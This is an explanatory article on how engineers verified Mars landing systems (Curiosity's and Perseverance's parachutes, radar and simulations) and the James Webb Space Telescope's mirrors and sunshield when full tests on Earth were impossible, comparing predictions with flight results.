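Gravity is the other obstacle to a full test on Earth. A rover weighs about 2.6 times as much on Earth as on Mars, so the engines, cables and wheels would carry too much weight. Engineers could correct the weight by building a copy with about 38% of the mass, but the same push from the engines would accelerate it too much.

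Engineers cannot completely "test as you fly" for such a landing, so they divide verification into domains, according to *Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Verification and Validation* (Villar, Giovingo and colleagues, 2018). One domain is the spacecraft's motion through the air, which engineers verify with an end-to-end simulation. Another, described in *Flight Systems Verification & Validation* (Giovingo, Chen and colleagues, 2018), is how the hardware and software interact inside the spacecraft. Engineers check this on test benches and on the spacecraft itself during assembly.

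### The evidence for each phase

Engineers test samples of heat shield material in an arc jet, a wind tunnel that heats gas with an electric arc. Such tests led the Curiosity project to abandon its first choice of material. The complete shield, 4.5 metres wide, does not fit in an arc jet, so engineers have to calculate the heating over its whole surface. They could check this calculation only in flight. Bose, White and colleagues (2013), in *A Reconstruction of Aerothermal Environment and Thermal Protection System Response*, did so using sensors in Curiosity's shield. Perseverance carried more sensors, and Tech Briefs' *Sensors Collect Crucial Data on Mars Landings with Arrival of Perseverance* reports that the temperatures inside its shield agreed with the predictions throughout the entry.

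Engineers flew the radar over desert terrain on a helicopter and a fighter jet. They also wrote a simple model that was deliberately pessimistic about the radar's range, and a detailed physics model, which they fitted to the field measurements. Way reports that the project used the pessimistic model for its standard simulation runs, then ran the detailed one before launch to check that it revealed no new problem. On Mars the radar detected the ground from farther away than in the simple model, as the detailed model had predicted.

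Engineers used separate rigs to test the unreeling of the sky crane's cables and the impact of the rover's wheels at touchdown. *Mars Science Laboratory Entry, Descent and Landing Overview*, a set of early design slides, states that the touchdown rig simulated only the final part of the descent. No rig tested a rover hanging on cables from a descent stage that was flying on its own engines under Martian gravity.

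Engineers needed to run the software on test benches with flight-like computers, partly because the landing simulation did not reproduce the software's timing exactly. The simulation ran two of the main programs one after the other, but they ran independently on the flight computer. Way found timing differences of up to 110 milliseconds. These were too small to affect the simulated trajectory, but Mars Polar Lander probably crashed because of a signal less than a third as long.

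Scientists also had to forecast the Martian atmosphere. For Perseverance, they used two regional weather models, one from Oregon State University and one from the Southwest Research Institute, as described in *Pre- and Post-entry, Descent and Landing Assessment of the Martian Atmosphere* (Mischna, Villar and colleagues, 2022). They compared both models with temperature profiles from orbiters, and outside experts reviewed the work in 2017 and 2018. In the last days before landing, the team would revise the forecast only if the newest density profiles between 10 and 20 kilometres fell outside three standard deviations plus 10 percent. The profiles stayed within that limit, so the team kept the forecast.

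Comparing two models helps find mistakes in either, but these two were not fully independent. Both took the conditions at the edges of their maps from the same global model at NASA's Ames Research Center, so an error there could have affected both. The comparison with orbiter data was the stronger check.

### The simulation that joined the parts

NASA's Langley Research Center combined these models in a program called POST2. For Curiosity, the program tracked 14 separate bodies, including the rover, the parachute and each ejected weight, and it included the flight software's guidance. Each Monte Carlo simulation covered about 8,000 landings and randomly varied 682 inputs.

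*DSENDS Simulation of Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing* (Burkhart, Aaron and O'Farrell, 2018) describes simulation as the only end-to-end representation of the landing apart from the landing itself. NASA's Mars programme therefore required more than one simulator. For Perseverance, JPL used its own, DSENDS, to check Langley's results. Schiaparelli's team had only one end-to-end simulator. A second simulator is good at exposing coding mistakes, but it won't reveal an error in a parachute model that both simulators use.

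Curiosity's engineers worried about area oscillations, which Schiaparelli's simulation later left out. They placed the parachute 10.3 capsule diameters behind the capsule, instead of the 8.5 used on NASA's Viking landers of the 1970s, so that the capsule's wake would disturb it less. The landing site was also low enough that they could reduce the planned opening speed from Mach 2.05 to Mach 1.70. Both changes made the landing depend less on a part of the model that engineers had reason to distrust. In flight, the canopy partly collapsed once and then stayed open.

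### Two torn parachutes

Engineers had long qualified Mars parachutes by showing in low-speed tests on Earth that they could bear more than the highest load expected on Mars. The parachutes for the 2004 rovers Spirit and Opportunity had to survive 24,200 pounds of force (about 108 kilonewtons), 25 percent above the calculated maximum. Curiosity's parachute had a flight limit of 65,000 pounds (about 289 kilonewtons). In its tests in a large wind tunnel at Ames, the canopy had netting around its edge to stop it from turning inside out, but the parachute that flew to Mars had none.

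NASA's Low-Density Supersonic Decelerator project, which was developing ways to land heavier payloads, cast doubt on this practice. A balloon and then rockets carried a saucer-shaped vehicle high above the Pacific, where it released a parachute 100 feet (30 metres) wide at more than twice the speed of sound. During the first flight, on 28 June 2014, the parachute tore soon after it began to inflate. JPL published photographs of the damaged canopy in *LDSD Chute* (2014).

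The team changed the design and added more high-strength Kevlar, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA confident in finding fix for test parachute failure*. Before the next flight, engineers tested the new parachute by pulling it with a rocket sled at China Lake, California. Both sled tests succeeded, according to space journalist Leonard David. On 8 June 2015, the parachute opened fully or almost fully at about Mach 2.35, then ripped apart a split second later, SpaceNews reported.

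A sled can pull hard on a parachute, but it cannot reproduce inflation in thin air at supersonic speed. Curiosity's parachute reached its first peak load only 0.64 seconds after its lines went tight. If fabric unfolds that fast and unevenly, some of it may carry far more than its share of the total force. A low-speed test at the same total force could then overestimate the parachute's strength.

Curiosity's parachute was smaller than the two that tore, had a different shape, and had worked on Mars, so the failures did not prove that it was weak. But engineers knew from Mars only that it could take about 35,000 pounds, a little over half of its rated load of 65,000. Their confidence in the rest came from the kind of test that the two failures had called into question.

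### The ASPIRE rocket tests

NASA responded with ASPIRE (Advanced Supersonic Parachute Inflation Research and Experiments). The agency had not tested a full-size parachute of Curiosity's type at supersonic speed for more than 40 years. Rockets launched from Wallops Island, Virginia, carried three parachutes to altitudes where the air is as thin as on Mars and released them at the speeds at which a parachute would open there. The second and third had the same shape as the first but were made of stronger materials.

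| Flight | Parachute | Planned peak load (pounds) | Measured peak load (pounds) | Mach number at inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2017 | copy of Curiosity's | 35,000 | 32,400 | 1.77 |
| 31 March 2018 | strengthened | 47,000 | 55,800 | 1.97 |
| 7 September 2018 | strengthened | 70,000 | 67,400 | 1.85 |

All three parachutes survived their test flights. The first flight mainly tested the method. Engineers repeated conditions the design had already survived on Mars, so a failure would have pointed to a problem with the rocket test. The third flight was the most demanding, with a target load of 140 percent of the highest that Perseverance's parachute was expected to face. JPL's *Mars 2020 Parachute a Go* (2018) calls the parachute's inflation on that flight the fastest in history for one of its size.

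Perseverance's parachute probably bore a little over half the load in 2021 that the third ASPIRE parachute withstood. Curiosity's parachute opened at a dynamic pressure of 494 pascals and Perseverance's at 518, so scaling up Curiosity's load gives about 36,000 pounds for Perseverance.

An important test exception in ASPIRE was that the parachutes opened behind a slender payload 0.74 metres across, while a Mars capsule is 4.5 metres across and leaves a much wider wake. The flights therefore gave good evidence that the fabric was strong enough, but weak evidence about how the parachute would swing a capsule, the effect that led to Schiaparelli's crash.

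### Predicted and actual landings

In the next table, the figures for Curiosity's parachute come from *Reconstruction of the Mars Science Laboratory Parachute Performance*, by Cruz, Way and colleagues, and the other Curiosity figures come from Way. The Perseverance figures come from *Assessment of M2020 Terrain Relative Landing Accuracy* (2021), by Mohan, Johnson and colleagues.

| Landing | Quantity | Predicted | Actual | Limit |
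|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Peak parachute force | 175 kilonewtons | 154 | 289 |
| Curiosity | Peak rotation rate | 53 degrees per second | 69 | 120 |
| Curiosity | Peak angular acceleration | 10.4 radians per second squared | 10.9 | 37.1 |
| Curiosity | Final descent speed | 0.75 metres per second | about 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Perseverance | Distance from chosen landing point | 33 metres | 5 | 60 |

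Curiosity landed 2.4 kilometres from its target, well within the required 12.5 kilometres. About a quarter of the simulated landings came closer. These are good results, but some of the comparisons are easier than true forecasts. For the parachute force, Cruz and colleagues reran the simulation after the landing, starting from the speed and air density that Curiosity had actually met. This is a fair test of the parachute model, but it excludes any errors in predicting those conditions before the landing.

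The upper atmosphere was the largest surprise on both flights. Curiosity slowed so quickly above 50 kilometres that its guidance began after 45.9 seconds, earlier than in any of the roughly 8,000 simulated landings. Way estimates that air density, drag or both together were about 20 percent higher than expected. In 2021, the air at high altitude was up to 150 percent denser than predicted, and Perseverance's guidance also began early. Neither error mattered much, because a capsule loses little speed at that height and the guidance could correct the path afterwards. Below 40 kilometres, the density forecast for Perseverance was accurate to within 12 percent.

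The forecast's accuracy is harder to judge over the last 10 kilometres. Perseverance had no instruments measuring the air there during descent, so Mischna and colleagues reconstructed conditions from the forecast temperatures and a surface pressure measured days later. The reconstruction and the forecast agree closely at those heights partly because the reconstruction used the forecast's temperatures.

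Curiosity also slowed down more gradually than expected just before its parachute opened. This phase took 19.25 seconds instead of the planned 17, and the capsule lost an extra 340 metres or so of altitude. Gale Crater was low enough that this didn't matter, but it might have mattered at a higher site.

The error in the final descent speed could have been more serious. When the rover separated, the software stopped using four of the radar's six beams to measure speed, because they might have locked onto the rover hanging below. The other two could not determine vertical speed by themselves, so the software calculated it from the measured acceleration and an assumed value for gravity. Gravity at the landing site was slightly weaker than this value, so the software overestimated how fast the rover was descending and slowed it by about 0.1 metres per second too much.

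Curiosity touched down gently as a result. If local gravity had been stronger than assumed by the same amount, the rover would have hit the ground at about its limit of 0.85 metres per second, putting heavy loads on its wheels and suspension. Way writes that engineers did not fully appreciate before the flight how sensitive touchdown speed was to local gravity. The simulation used a simple gravity model, although a much more detailed one was available. When analysts later used the detailed model, the slowest simulated touchdowns were 0.08 metres per second slower, so it would have revealed most of the effect.

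Way recommended that future missions keep at least three beams in use until touchdown. Karlgaard and colleagues put Perseverance's touchdown speed at 0.83 metres per second. Their figure includes sideways motion, so it is not directly comparable with Curiosity's limit, although the two numbers are close.

### How much two successes prove

As a simple count, two landings prove very little. If each attempt fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of two successes is (1 − *p*)². The highest failure rate that would still produce this result at least 5 percent of the time is

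*p* = 1 − √0.05 ≈ 0.78

Two successes in two attempts therefore support only the claim, with 95 percent confidence, that the system fails less than 78 percent of the time.

The record is longer if all of NASA's Mars rovers are counted. NASASpaceflight's *NASA, Perseverance in epicly successful entry, descent, and landing at Jezero Crater* (2021) points to NASA's perfect record with them. Perseverance was the fifth success in a row, which lowers the bound to 45 percent. But the first three rovers landed on airbags, and counting only rovers leaves out Mars Polar Lander.

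The measurements are much better evidence than the count of successful landings. Curiosity's parachute carried 53 percent of its rated load and the capsule rotated at 58 percent of the permitted rate, so moderately worse conditions would probably not have pushed either past its limit. A landing at 99 percent of every limit would also count as a success, but it would be far less reassuring. Measurements can also expose a danger in a successful landing, as they did with the gravity error. They provide little evidence about sudden failures, such as an explosive charge that doesn't fire, because those may give no sign of how close they were to happening.

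### What Perseverance inherited

Perseverance's engineers relied heavily on Curiosity's landing as the end-to-end test they could not run on Earth. In *Computational Aerothermodynamic Environments for the Mars 2020 Entry Capsule*, Wise, Prabhu and colleagues describe a capsule based on Curiosity's design. The radar and the inertial measurement unit had also flown on Curiosity. Giovingo and colleagues report that Perseverance's verification programme was based on Curiosity's and had a smaller team than Curiosity's.

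This was reasonable, but Perseverance weighed 1,026 kilograms, about 14 percent more than Curiosity, and followed a different path to a site at a different altitude. The European rules for reused products would require new qualification work after changes like these. Perseverance's engineers did much of that work by recalculating the heating, running the landing simulations for the new site, and testing the parachute at loads that Curiosity's parachute had never experienced.

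The main addition was terrain-relative navigation. A camera photographed the ground during the parachute descent, and a computer matched the pictures with a map to find the rover's position and choose a safe place to land. Without it, Perseverance could not have aimed for safe spots among the hazards of Jezero Crater. According to JPL slides (2021), engineers gave the new system a simple interface that "does no harm" to the landing system already flown on Curiosity. If the navigation failed, the older system could still land the rover, though with a greater chance of coming down on a hazard.

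## Webb's telescope: a cold test, and final proof by calculation

NASA launched the James Webb Space Telescope on 25 December 2021 without ever testing its whole mirror as it would work in space. Engineers had measured the mirrors and instruments separately, checked the assembled telescope in a cold vacuum chamber in 2017, and calculated how sharp its images would be. The images turned out sharper than NASA required. The biggest surprise was a micrometeoroid that damaged one part of the mirror far more than the models had suggested.

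### Why one test was not enough

Webb observes infrared light, which warm objects emit, so its own mirrors must be very cold. They work at 35 to 55 kelvin (−238 to −218 °C) in the shade of a large sunshield, 1.5 million kilometres from Earth. The main mirror is 6.6 metres across, too wide for the rocket's nose cone, so it is made of 18 hexagonal segments, six of which folded back for launch. The segments are beryllium, a light metal.

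To form a sharp image, light from every part of the mirror has to arrive in step. The wavefront error measures how far out of step it is. NASA set the requirement as a Strehl ratio, which compares the peak brightness of a star's image with that from a perfect telescope. The ratio had to be at least 0.8 at a wavelength of 2 micrometres. A standard approximation converts this into a limit on the wavefront error:

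Strehl ratio ≈ exp[−(2π × wavefront error ÷ wavelength)²]

An error of 150 nanometres rms gives exp(−0.222), or 0.80. The combined error from the mirrors, the instruments and any movement between them had to stay within those 150 nanometres.

Barto, Atkinson and colleagues write in *Verification approach for large, complex optical systems* that a complete test would have needed a chamber that held its temperature steady to within 0.1 kelvin. It would also have needed a cold flat mirror 6.6 metres wide, or another source of parallel light that could fill the telescope. They thought some of this was technically achievable, but not within a practical test programme. NASA planned to use Chamber A at Johnson Space Center in Houston, one of the largest vacuum chambers in the world. Yang and Glazer (2023) note in *James Webb Space Telescope Optical Telescope Element / Integrated Science Instrument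 Module* that even this chamber could not hold the whole observatory.

Gravity would have distorted the result anyway. Webb's main mirror has about a ninth of the mass per square metre of Hubble's, so its segments bend noticeably under their own weight. *James Webb Space Telescope (JWST) optical telescope element and integrated science instrument* (Kimble, Feinberg and colleagues, 2018) gives a model's estimate that the main mirror's error on Earth would be at least 158 nanometres, more than the whole observatory was allowed in space. A ground test also could not measure the mirrors' final alignment, because the operators would set it only after launch.

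NASA made verification easier by dropping one of its original image-quality requirements, the one for a wavelength of 1 micrometre. *The James Webb Space Telescope Mission* (McElwain, Feinberg and colleagues, 2023) explains that the project removed it in 2005, partly because of concerns about verifying the mirrors to that standard.

### From single segments to a rehearsal

The team measured each property at the level of assembly where it could be measured most accurately, then checked it more coarsely after assembly. In Chamber A, for example, each pixel of the main measuring instrument would cover about 30 millimetres of mirror, too much to show the finer polishing errors. The formal evidence for each segment's shape therefore came from tests of individual segments.

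A beryllium mirror changes shape as it cools. Technicians at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center measured each segment cold, and polishers then reworked it at room temperature so that it would have the right shape when cold. After coating the segments with gold, the team measured them cold a second time. Barto and colleagues count three independent test set-ups at room temperature and three in the cold, though the last of the cold ones covered only parts of nine segments.

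Engineers at Goddard assembled Webb's science instruments into one module. They tested it cold three times between 2013 and 2016, for nearly 300 days in total, using a device that imitated the light from the telescope.

Tests of a spacecraft's parts can miss the conditions that matter most to the whole spacecraft. Menzel, Bussman and colleagues point out in *Systems Engineering on the James Webb Space Telescope* that the worst conditions for a component are not necessarily the worst for the system. The project therefore had separate leads for optical, thermal, mechanical and electrical performance, who made sure that each test also produced the data needed for the final calculations.

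Before risking the real telescope in Chamber A, the team rehearsed with Pathfinder, a partial copy with two spare mirror segments, a spare secondary mirror and a representative frame. Vibration in the chamber blurred the images, so the team chose a method that averaged the positions of separate spots of light, which the vibration affected much less.

### A hundred days in Chamber A

NASA tested the telescope and instruments together from 13 July to 21 October 2017. *Thermal Model Performance for the James Webb Space Telescope OTIS Cryo-Vacuum Test* (Yang, Glazer and colleagues) describes this as the most complex cryogenic test NASA had carried out. Helium cooled the inner walls to 20 kelvin. The telescope took 32 days to reach stable conditions, one fewer than the thermal model had predicted. Hurricane Harvey then flooded the area. A power cut would have set the test back by weeks, but the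 power stayed on.

Kimble and colleagues distinguish formal verifications from cross-checks. The formal verifications included the main mirror's overall curvature, the positions of the mirrors relative to one another, and the alignment between the instruments and the fixed optics behind the main mirror. This alignment was especially important because nobody could adjust it in flight. To measure it, engineers placed small lights at the telescope's intermediate focus and pointed some of them towards the instruments. The images were badly distorted, but the engineers could calculate how, and so work out the alignment from the distortion.

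The chamber tests provided only cross-checks of the mirrors' shapes. An interferometer high in the chamber measured all 18 segments. In an end-to-end test, lights sent beams out through the telescope to three flat mirrors, each 1.5 metres wide, which reflected them back through the whole optical system to the instruments. This test resembled the cheap one that reviewers had proposed for Hubble in 1981. It covered only parts of the mirror but could still reveal a gross error.

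The test produced several unpleasant surprises:

| Observation | Main cause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| One segment, B3, looked distorted | A thermal blanket was pressing on a target attached for the test | No effect in flight |
| The main mirror's shape oscillated by more than 100 nanometres | Heaters in an electronics compartment, on supports much stiffer than those used in flight | Very small effect predicted in flight |
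| The error rose by 360 nanometres after a shutter opened and let in heat | Too little slack in the blankets and in a light-blocking skirt around the mirror | Technicians restored some of the slack |
| Part of the frame was 22 kelvin warmer than predicted | Mistakes in the thermal model, including a bracket left unconnected | Engineers corrected the model |
| Single segments suddenly tilted | Probably the release of stress after cooling | Continued in orbit |

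The first two problems came mostly from test exceptions, and the team had to spend time showing that they would not matter in flight. The missing slack was a real fault. The design included enough slack, but some was lost during installation, so a calculation based on the drawings would not have found the fault.

The chamber test left out the sunshield and the spacecraft body, which the prime contractor, Northrop Grumman, tested separately at higher temperatures. Heated plates stood in for the spacecraft body and the warmer inner part of the sunshield's top layer. The test also used a substitute for most of the cooler that keeps the mid-infrared instrument at its working temperature of about 6 kelvin.

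According to Yang and Glazer, the vast majority of temperatures were within 3 kelvin of the predictions once conditions were stable. However, the test included only one steady condition, so it checked the thermal model less well for others. The thermal evidence for the instruments was stronger, because earlier tests of their module had included both warmer and colder conditions.

### What Hubble changed

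Perkin-Elmer had relied on the same null corrector to make and check Hubble's mirror, so Webb's project required optical parts to be verified with equipment independent of the equipment used to make them.

The project also kept a table of cross-checks, with the uncertainty of each measurement. If two results differed by more than their uncertainties allowed, someone had to find out why. Such a rule might have stopped Perkin-Elmer from dismissing the two instruments that contradicted its null corrector. Webb's team faced a similar conflict when the chamber measurement of segment B3 disagreed with the earlier test of the segment by itself. The chamber measurement was less accurate, but the team still investigated. They moved the segment back by 2 millimetres to relieve the suspected pressure, and most of the distortion disappeared.

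McElwain and colleagues describe another safeguard, in which a separate group within the project analysed the important optical results with its own software. Outside experts also reviewed the optical programme.

### Subtracting gravity and combining errors

To predict a mirror's shape in space, engineers measured it on Earth, calculated how much it sagged, and subtracted the sag:

shape in space = measured shape − calculated sag

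The answer can be much less certain than the measurement. Suppose that one spot on a mirror measures 100 nanometres too low and the model predicts that gravity accounts for 90 of them, leaving a polishing error of 10. If the model overestimates the sag by 10 percent, the real sag is about 82 nanometres and the polishing error is about 18, so the calculation has missed almost half of it.

The sag model also predicted the pattern of distortion that gravity would cause across the segments, so engineers could check it in Chamber A. The measured pattern agreed well with the prediction, except at segment B3. Measuring the segments in orbit, without gravity, gave a better check. McElwain and colleagues found that these measurements closely matched the ground measurements once the predicted sag was subtracted.

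The team also had to add up errors from many sources. If the error patterns are unrelated, a bump in one will sometimes coincide with a hollow in another, so the total is smaller than the simple sum. It is the root sum of squares:

total error = √(*a*² + *b*² + *c*² + …)

Four unrelated errors of 50 nanometres each therefore give √(4 × 50²) = 100 nanometres, well within Webb's limit of 150. But this kind of error budget assumes that the errors are independent. If all four have the same shape, perhaps because one faulty instrument caused them, they add up to 200 nanometres and the telescope fails.

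Large errors also account for most of the total. Webb's main camera had a fixed error of about 61 nanometres in orbit, and movement typically contributed 13. Together they make √(61² + 13²) ≈ 62 nanometres, so removing all the movement would have reduced the total by only about one nanometre. In Chamber A, the main mirror's measured error was 182 nanometres, against the model's 158. By the same formula, it takes an unrelated error of √(182² − 158²) ≈ 90 nanometres to produce that 24-nanometre difference. Part of that error came from the measurement itself and part from segment B3.

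The team was more cautious with the requirement that images stay stable over time. It assumed that the worst wavefront error, thermal distortion and image motion would all happen together, although this was unlikely.

### Mirrors that can move

A telescope with fixed mirrors would have to keep them in place to within tens of nanometres through launch and cooling. Each of Webb's 18 primary mirror segments has six actuators to move and tilt it and a seventh to change its curvature. Six more move the secondary mirror, for a total of 132. The actuators can move in steps of about 8 nanometres over a range of 21 millimetres. The segments therefore only had to end up close enough to their correct positions for the actuators to align them, as long as the operators could tell from the images how to move them.

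Engineers kept a budget of everything that might use up this range, including assembly errors, shifts during launch and the uncertainty of each test. They then simulated many possible telescopes, varying every measured property within its uncertainty, and aligned each one using the flight alignment software. Barto and colleagues explain that this gave a more realistic forecast than adding up the uncertainties. The optical tests left a total uncertainty of about 69 nanometres, but most of this came from broad, smooth errors, which the actuators can partly correct.

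Webb's first images, in February 2022, showed every star 18 times, once for each mirror segment. The operators tilted the segments one by one to find out which image came from which segment, stacked the images, and then brought the light from all the segments into phase. They had practised this on a one-sixth-scale telescope and more than a hundred times in simulation. They finished on 23 April, a day ahead of schedule. The largest correction towards or away from the sky was 0.28 millimetres, which left 91 percent of the available range unused. The largest sideways correction was 1.2 millimetres, which left only 32 percent unused.

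Adjusting the mirrors cannot smooth out fine polishing errors or move a misplaced instrument. It can also repeat Hubble's mistake in a new form. The operators align the mirrors using images from one camera, and they have to subtract the camera's own errors, which engineers measured on the ground. If those measurements had been wrong, the operators would have set the mirrors to compensate for a fault that did not exist. They therefore also checked the alignment with the other instruments, and found no significant error that they could still correct.

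### Predictions and performance in orbit

The pointing figures in this table come from *The Science Performance of JWST as Characterized in Commissioning* (Rigby, Perrin and colleagues, 2022), and the others come from McElwain and colleagues.

| Quantity | Before launch | In orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Total wavefront error | limit of 150 nanometres | about 80 |
| Light-collecting area | at least 25 square metres | 25.4 |
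| Pointing jitter | 6–7 milliarcseconds predicted | about 1 |
| Drift from heaters switching on and off | 3.5 nanometres predicted | 2.5 |
| Drift from the skirt and blankets | 9 nanometres predicted | 4.5 |
| Drift from slow bending of the frame | 17 nanometres predicted | 17.9 |

The first row makes Webb look better than it should. The limit applied to the telescope after five and a half years of wear, and engineers compared it with predictions that assumed worst-case conditions and included extra allowances for model errors. McElwain and colleagues warn against comparing the limit directly with a new telescope's performance.

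The drifts are a fairer test of the models, and the predictions were good, but the heater prediction was accurate only because engineers had added to the model a stiff bundle of cables that the original version left out. The frame also bent faster than predicted, and the models greatly overestimated some short-lived drifts. Nobody had validated the models for such changes over time.

Engineers also could not test Webb's pointing system as a whole on the ground. It now performs much better than expected, but in the first months the telescope often took too long to settle after turning. They fixed this by changing settings and uploading new software.

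Verifying the telescope in pieces led engineers to underestimate stray light. They knew that light from one small area of sky could bypass the main mirror and enter the instruments, but they had calculated that the effect would be negligible. In orbit, some of this light glanced off structures inside the instruments and reached the detectors. The combined model had included the instruments' optics but not the detailed shapes of those structures. After engineers added them, the model reproduced the stray light. Astronomers can mostly avoid the problem by scheduling observations for times when no bright star is in that area of sky.

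### The micrometeoroid strike of 2022

Between 22 and 24 May 2022, a micrometeoroid hit segment C3. Rigby and colleagues report that pre-launch models had predicted an average of 16 nanometres of added error per segment over six years. The strike added more than ten times that much to C3 at once.

The effect on the whole telescope was much smaller. An error of 160 nanometres on one of 18 equal segments is equivalent to 160 ÷ √18 ≈ 38 nanometres over the entire mirror. If the telescope already had an error of 70 nanometres, the total would rise by about 10, to √(70² + 38²) ≈ 80. The actual increase was close to this, at 9 nanometres after the operators had adjusted the segment. McElwain and colleagues estimate that about ten such strikes could bring the telescope to its limit of 150 nanometres.

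The rate of impacts seemed to match the forecast, so the doubt is mainly about how much damage an impact does. Laboratories could not fire particles as fast as micrometeoroids travel, and the pre-launch tests did not account for how cold changes the mirror's stiffness. The damage is still hard to model. *Shedding Light on Large Space-Based Telescopes*, a 2025 study of mirror damage, puts the energy of the strike at 7 to 26 joules. For an 8-joule impact, the two models it uses predict damage 2.2 and 24 millimetres wide. A laboratory impact of that energy caused damage 14 millimetres wide, though the mirror was glass, not beryllium like Webb's.

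The operators now limit how long Webb faces its direction of travel, where fast micrometeoroids are more common. According to *Euclid Data Release 1 (DR1)* (2026), Webb had recorded 25 impacts by January 2023, and only the one on C3 left a measurable error after correction. *Model-Based Retrieval of Four Years of JWST/NIRCam Wavefronts* (2026) shows that C3 is still damaged but finds no major decline in individual segments over time. The May 2022 strike may have been unlucky. But Webb's later record cannot show whether the original forecast would have been right, because the operators changed where the telescope points.

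## Webb's sunshield: unfolding under gravity what must unfold without it

Webb's sunshield is a stack of five plastic sheets about the size of a tennis court, and it had only one chance to unfold in space. Engineers could test the unfolding on Earth, but gravity pulled on the sheets and cables in ways that would not occur in orbit. The telescope also depended on hundreds of parts that had no backup, far too many for trials alone to show that all would work.

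### Five sheets, 107 pins and 90 cables

About 218,000 watts of sunlight fall on the sunshield. *The Design, Verification, and Performance of the James Webb Space Telescope* (Menzel, Davis and colleagues, 2023) explains that the first sheet reflects most of this light. The heat that gets through bounces between the sheets until it escapes into space at the edges. One side of the shield can therefore reach 400 kelvin while the telescope on the other side stays below 55.

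This works only if there are gaps between the sheets. According to *Genesis of the James Webb Space Telescope Architecture* (2025), the mission would have been lost if the shield had not fully opened, or if sheets had touched or torn. The designers did allow for some damage by making the second sheet identical to the first, in case the first developed a large tear.

The sheets are made of Kapton, a heat-resistant plastic, with a thin metallic coating. The two nearest the Sun are 0.05 millimetres thick and the others half that. For launch, technicians folded them like a fan onto two long pallets and fixed them with 107 pins through holes in the stack. *Managing Risk for the James Webb Space Telescope Deployment Mechanisms* (Kalia, Evans and colleagues, 2022) describes how each pin comes out. A split nut grips the pin, and a wire spring holds the nut together. An electric current melts a fuse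 wire, which frees the wire spring. The nut then opens, and another spring pushes the pin out of the sheets.

| Approximate time after launch | Step |
|---|---|
| 31 minutes | The solar array opens |
| 3 days | The two pallets swing down |
| 4 days | A tower lifts the telescope about 1.5 metres away from the spacecraft body |
| 5 days onwards | The pins come out, the protective covers roll up, two booms pull out the sheets, and cables tighten them |
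| 10 days | The secondary mirror swings into place |
| 12–13 days | The wings of the main mirror unfold |

Motors tighten the sheets by winding in 90 cables at six corners of the shield. Each corner has 15 cables, three for each sheet. Springs then keep the cables tight as the temperature changes. According to NASA, the sunshield's deployment involves 139 release devices, 70 hinges, eight motors and about 400 pulleys.

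### Taking the weight off

In the simplest kind of gravity offloading, a cable runs from the hardware over a pulley to a counterweight that weighs the same. This works fairly well for a rigid boom, because a few cables can carry its weight and it doesn't sag much between them.

But the supports change how the boom moves. To raise a 20-kilogram section of boom, the motor also has to set the 20-kilogram counterweight moving, so the section responds as though it had twice the mass. The pulley adds friction. It also has to follow the boom sideways, and if it lags behind, the slanting cable pulls on the boom:

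sideways force ≈ supported weight × lag ÷ cable length

A 10-metre cable that lags by 10 centimetres pulls back on a 20-kilogram section with a force of about 2 newtons. Friction makes the test harder than the flight, which is usually the safer error. A cable that pulls the boom forwards is more dangerous, because it can hide a weak motor.

The supports also limit which tests are possible. Menzel and colleagues report that technicians could test the secondary mirror's folding legs only with the telescope on its side, and the main mirror's wings only with it upright. The telescope was upright for the last test of the complete observatory, so the technicians let the legs begin to move without releasing them fully.

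A thin sheet is much harder to support because it has almost no stiffness. If a strip hangs between two supports, its sag is approximately

sag = weight per metre × span² ÷ (8 × tension)

A one-metre-wide strip of the thinner Kapton weighs about 0.35 newtons per metre of length. It sags by about 44 centimetres when stretched across 10 metres at a tension of 10 newtons. Reducing the sag to one centimetre would take about 44 times the tension, and engineers would then learn little from the test about cables and motors designed for a lower tension. Supports every metre would reduce the sag to about 4 millimetres at the original tension, but the supports would have to reach five stacked sheets and follow each fold as it opened, without catching on the film.

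Menzel and colleagues write that engineers could not effectively offload the sheets' weight. The engineers instead calculated the shape a perfect sheet would take under Earth's gravity and compared it with the measured shape. This is a good check of how technicians cut and tensioned the sheets, but weaker evidence of how loose film behaves during unfolding, because the film hangs and rubs on Earth but can drift in space. The design includes hundreds of magnets and clips to control the loose film. James Cooper, NASA's sunshield manager, said on NASA's mission blog that tensioning was "the hardest part to test on the ground", because the structures, motors, cables and sheets all affect one another.

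### Tests at one-third size and full size

Engineers did not test the full-size sunshield unfolded in a cold vacuum because it would have filled so much of any available chamber that the walls would have sent too much heat back to it. They tested a one-third-scale model instead and used the results to check their thermal calculations.

A one-third-scale model of the sunshield loses heat differently from the full-size shield. If the film is equally thick, the model has a ninth of the area to radiate heat but conducts just as much along the film, because the path is a third as wide and a third as long. Conduction is therefore nine times as important relative to radiation. A smaller model would have distorted this balance further, and a larger one would have been harder to test in the chamber. In orbit, the central mirror segments settled 1 to 6 kelvin warmer than predicted and the secondary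 mirror nearly 5 kelvin colder, all within the required limits.

The first full-size test of all five layers took place in July 2014, at room temperature and with test sheets. SatNews (2014) reported that seven engineers and six technicians spent about 20 hours unfolding and separating the layers. The test was partly meant to check the models before Northrop Grumman made the flight sheets.

Folding and unfolding the flight sunshield in October 2017 revealed several tears in its sheets, according to *James Webb Space Telescope* (2019), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office. The tears, partly caused by a workmanship error, delayed the project by two months. Engineers also added guards to the tensioning system to keep excess cable from snagging. The first unfolding took 30 days longer than planned. Northrop's programme manager, Scott Willoughby, said in *NASA's James Webb Space Telescope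 Could Face More Delays and Cost Overruns* that refolding was harder and took nearly two months.

Each full unfolding wore the sheets, so engineers set an allowance for this wear and limited the number of tests to stay within it. By early 2019, technicians had unfolded the flight sunshield twice and planned to do so only twice more. In the last test, in December 2020, engineers sent the spacecraft commands that set off all 139 of the sunshield's release devices and ran its eight motors.

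Technicians then had to fold the sheets again and reset all 178 release devices on the observatory. Menzel and colleagues compare this to packing a parachute, since the result depends on a final packing that nobody can test. The December test showed that the design could work and that the team knew how to pack it. To check the final packing, the project added mandatory inspections, and reviewers studied photographs and video of each reset.

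### The loose screws of 2018

In April 2018, Northrop put the spacecraft body and folded sunshield through an acoustic test. When technicians moved the spacecraft to another chamber for vibration tests, they found that some "screws and washers" had come off, SpaceNews reported. The hardware came from the covers that protect the folded sheets during launch.

Engineers worried that the fasteners might snag the sheets, so technicians tightened the lock nuts only until they were flush with the ends of the bolts. A common type of lock nut grips the bolt near the nut's outer end, so the bolt has to pass all the way through. On Webb's covers, the flush fit prevented the nuts from locking properly.

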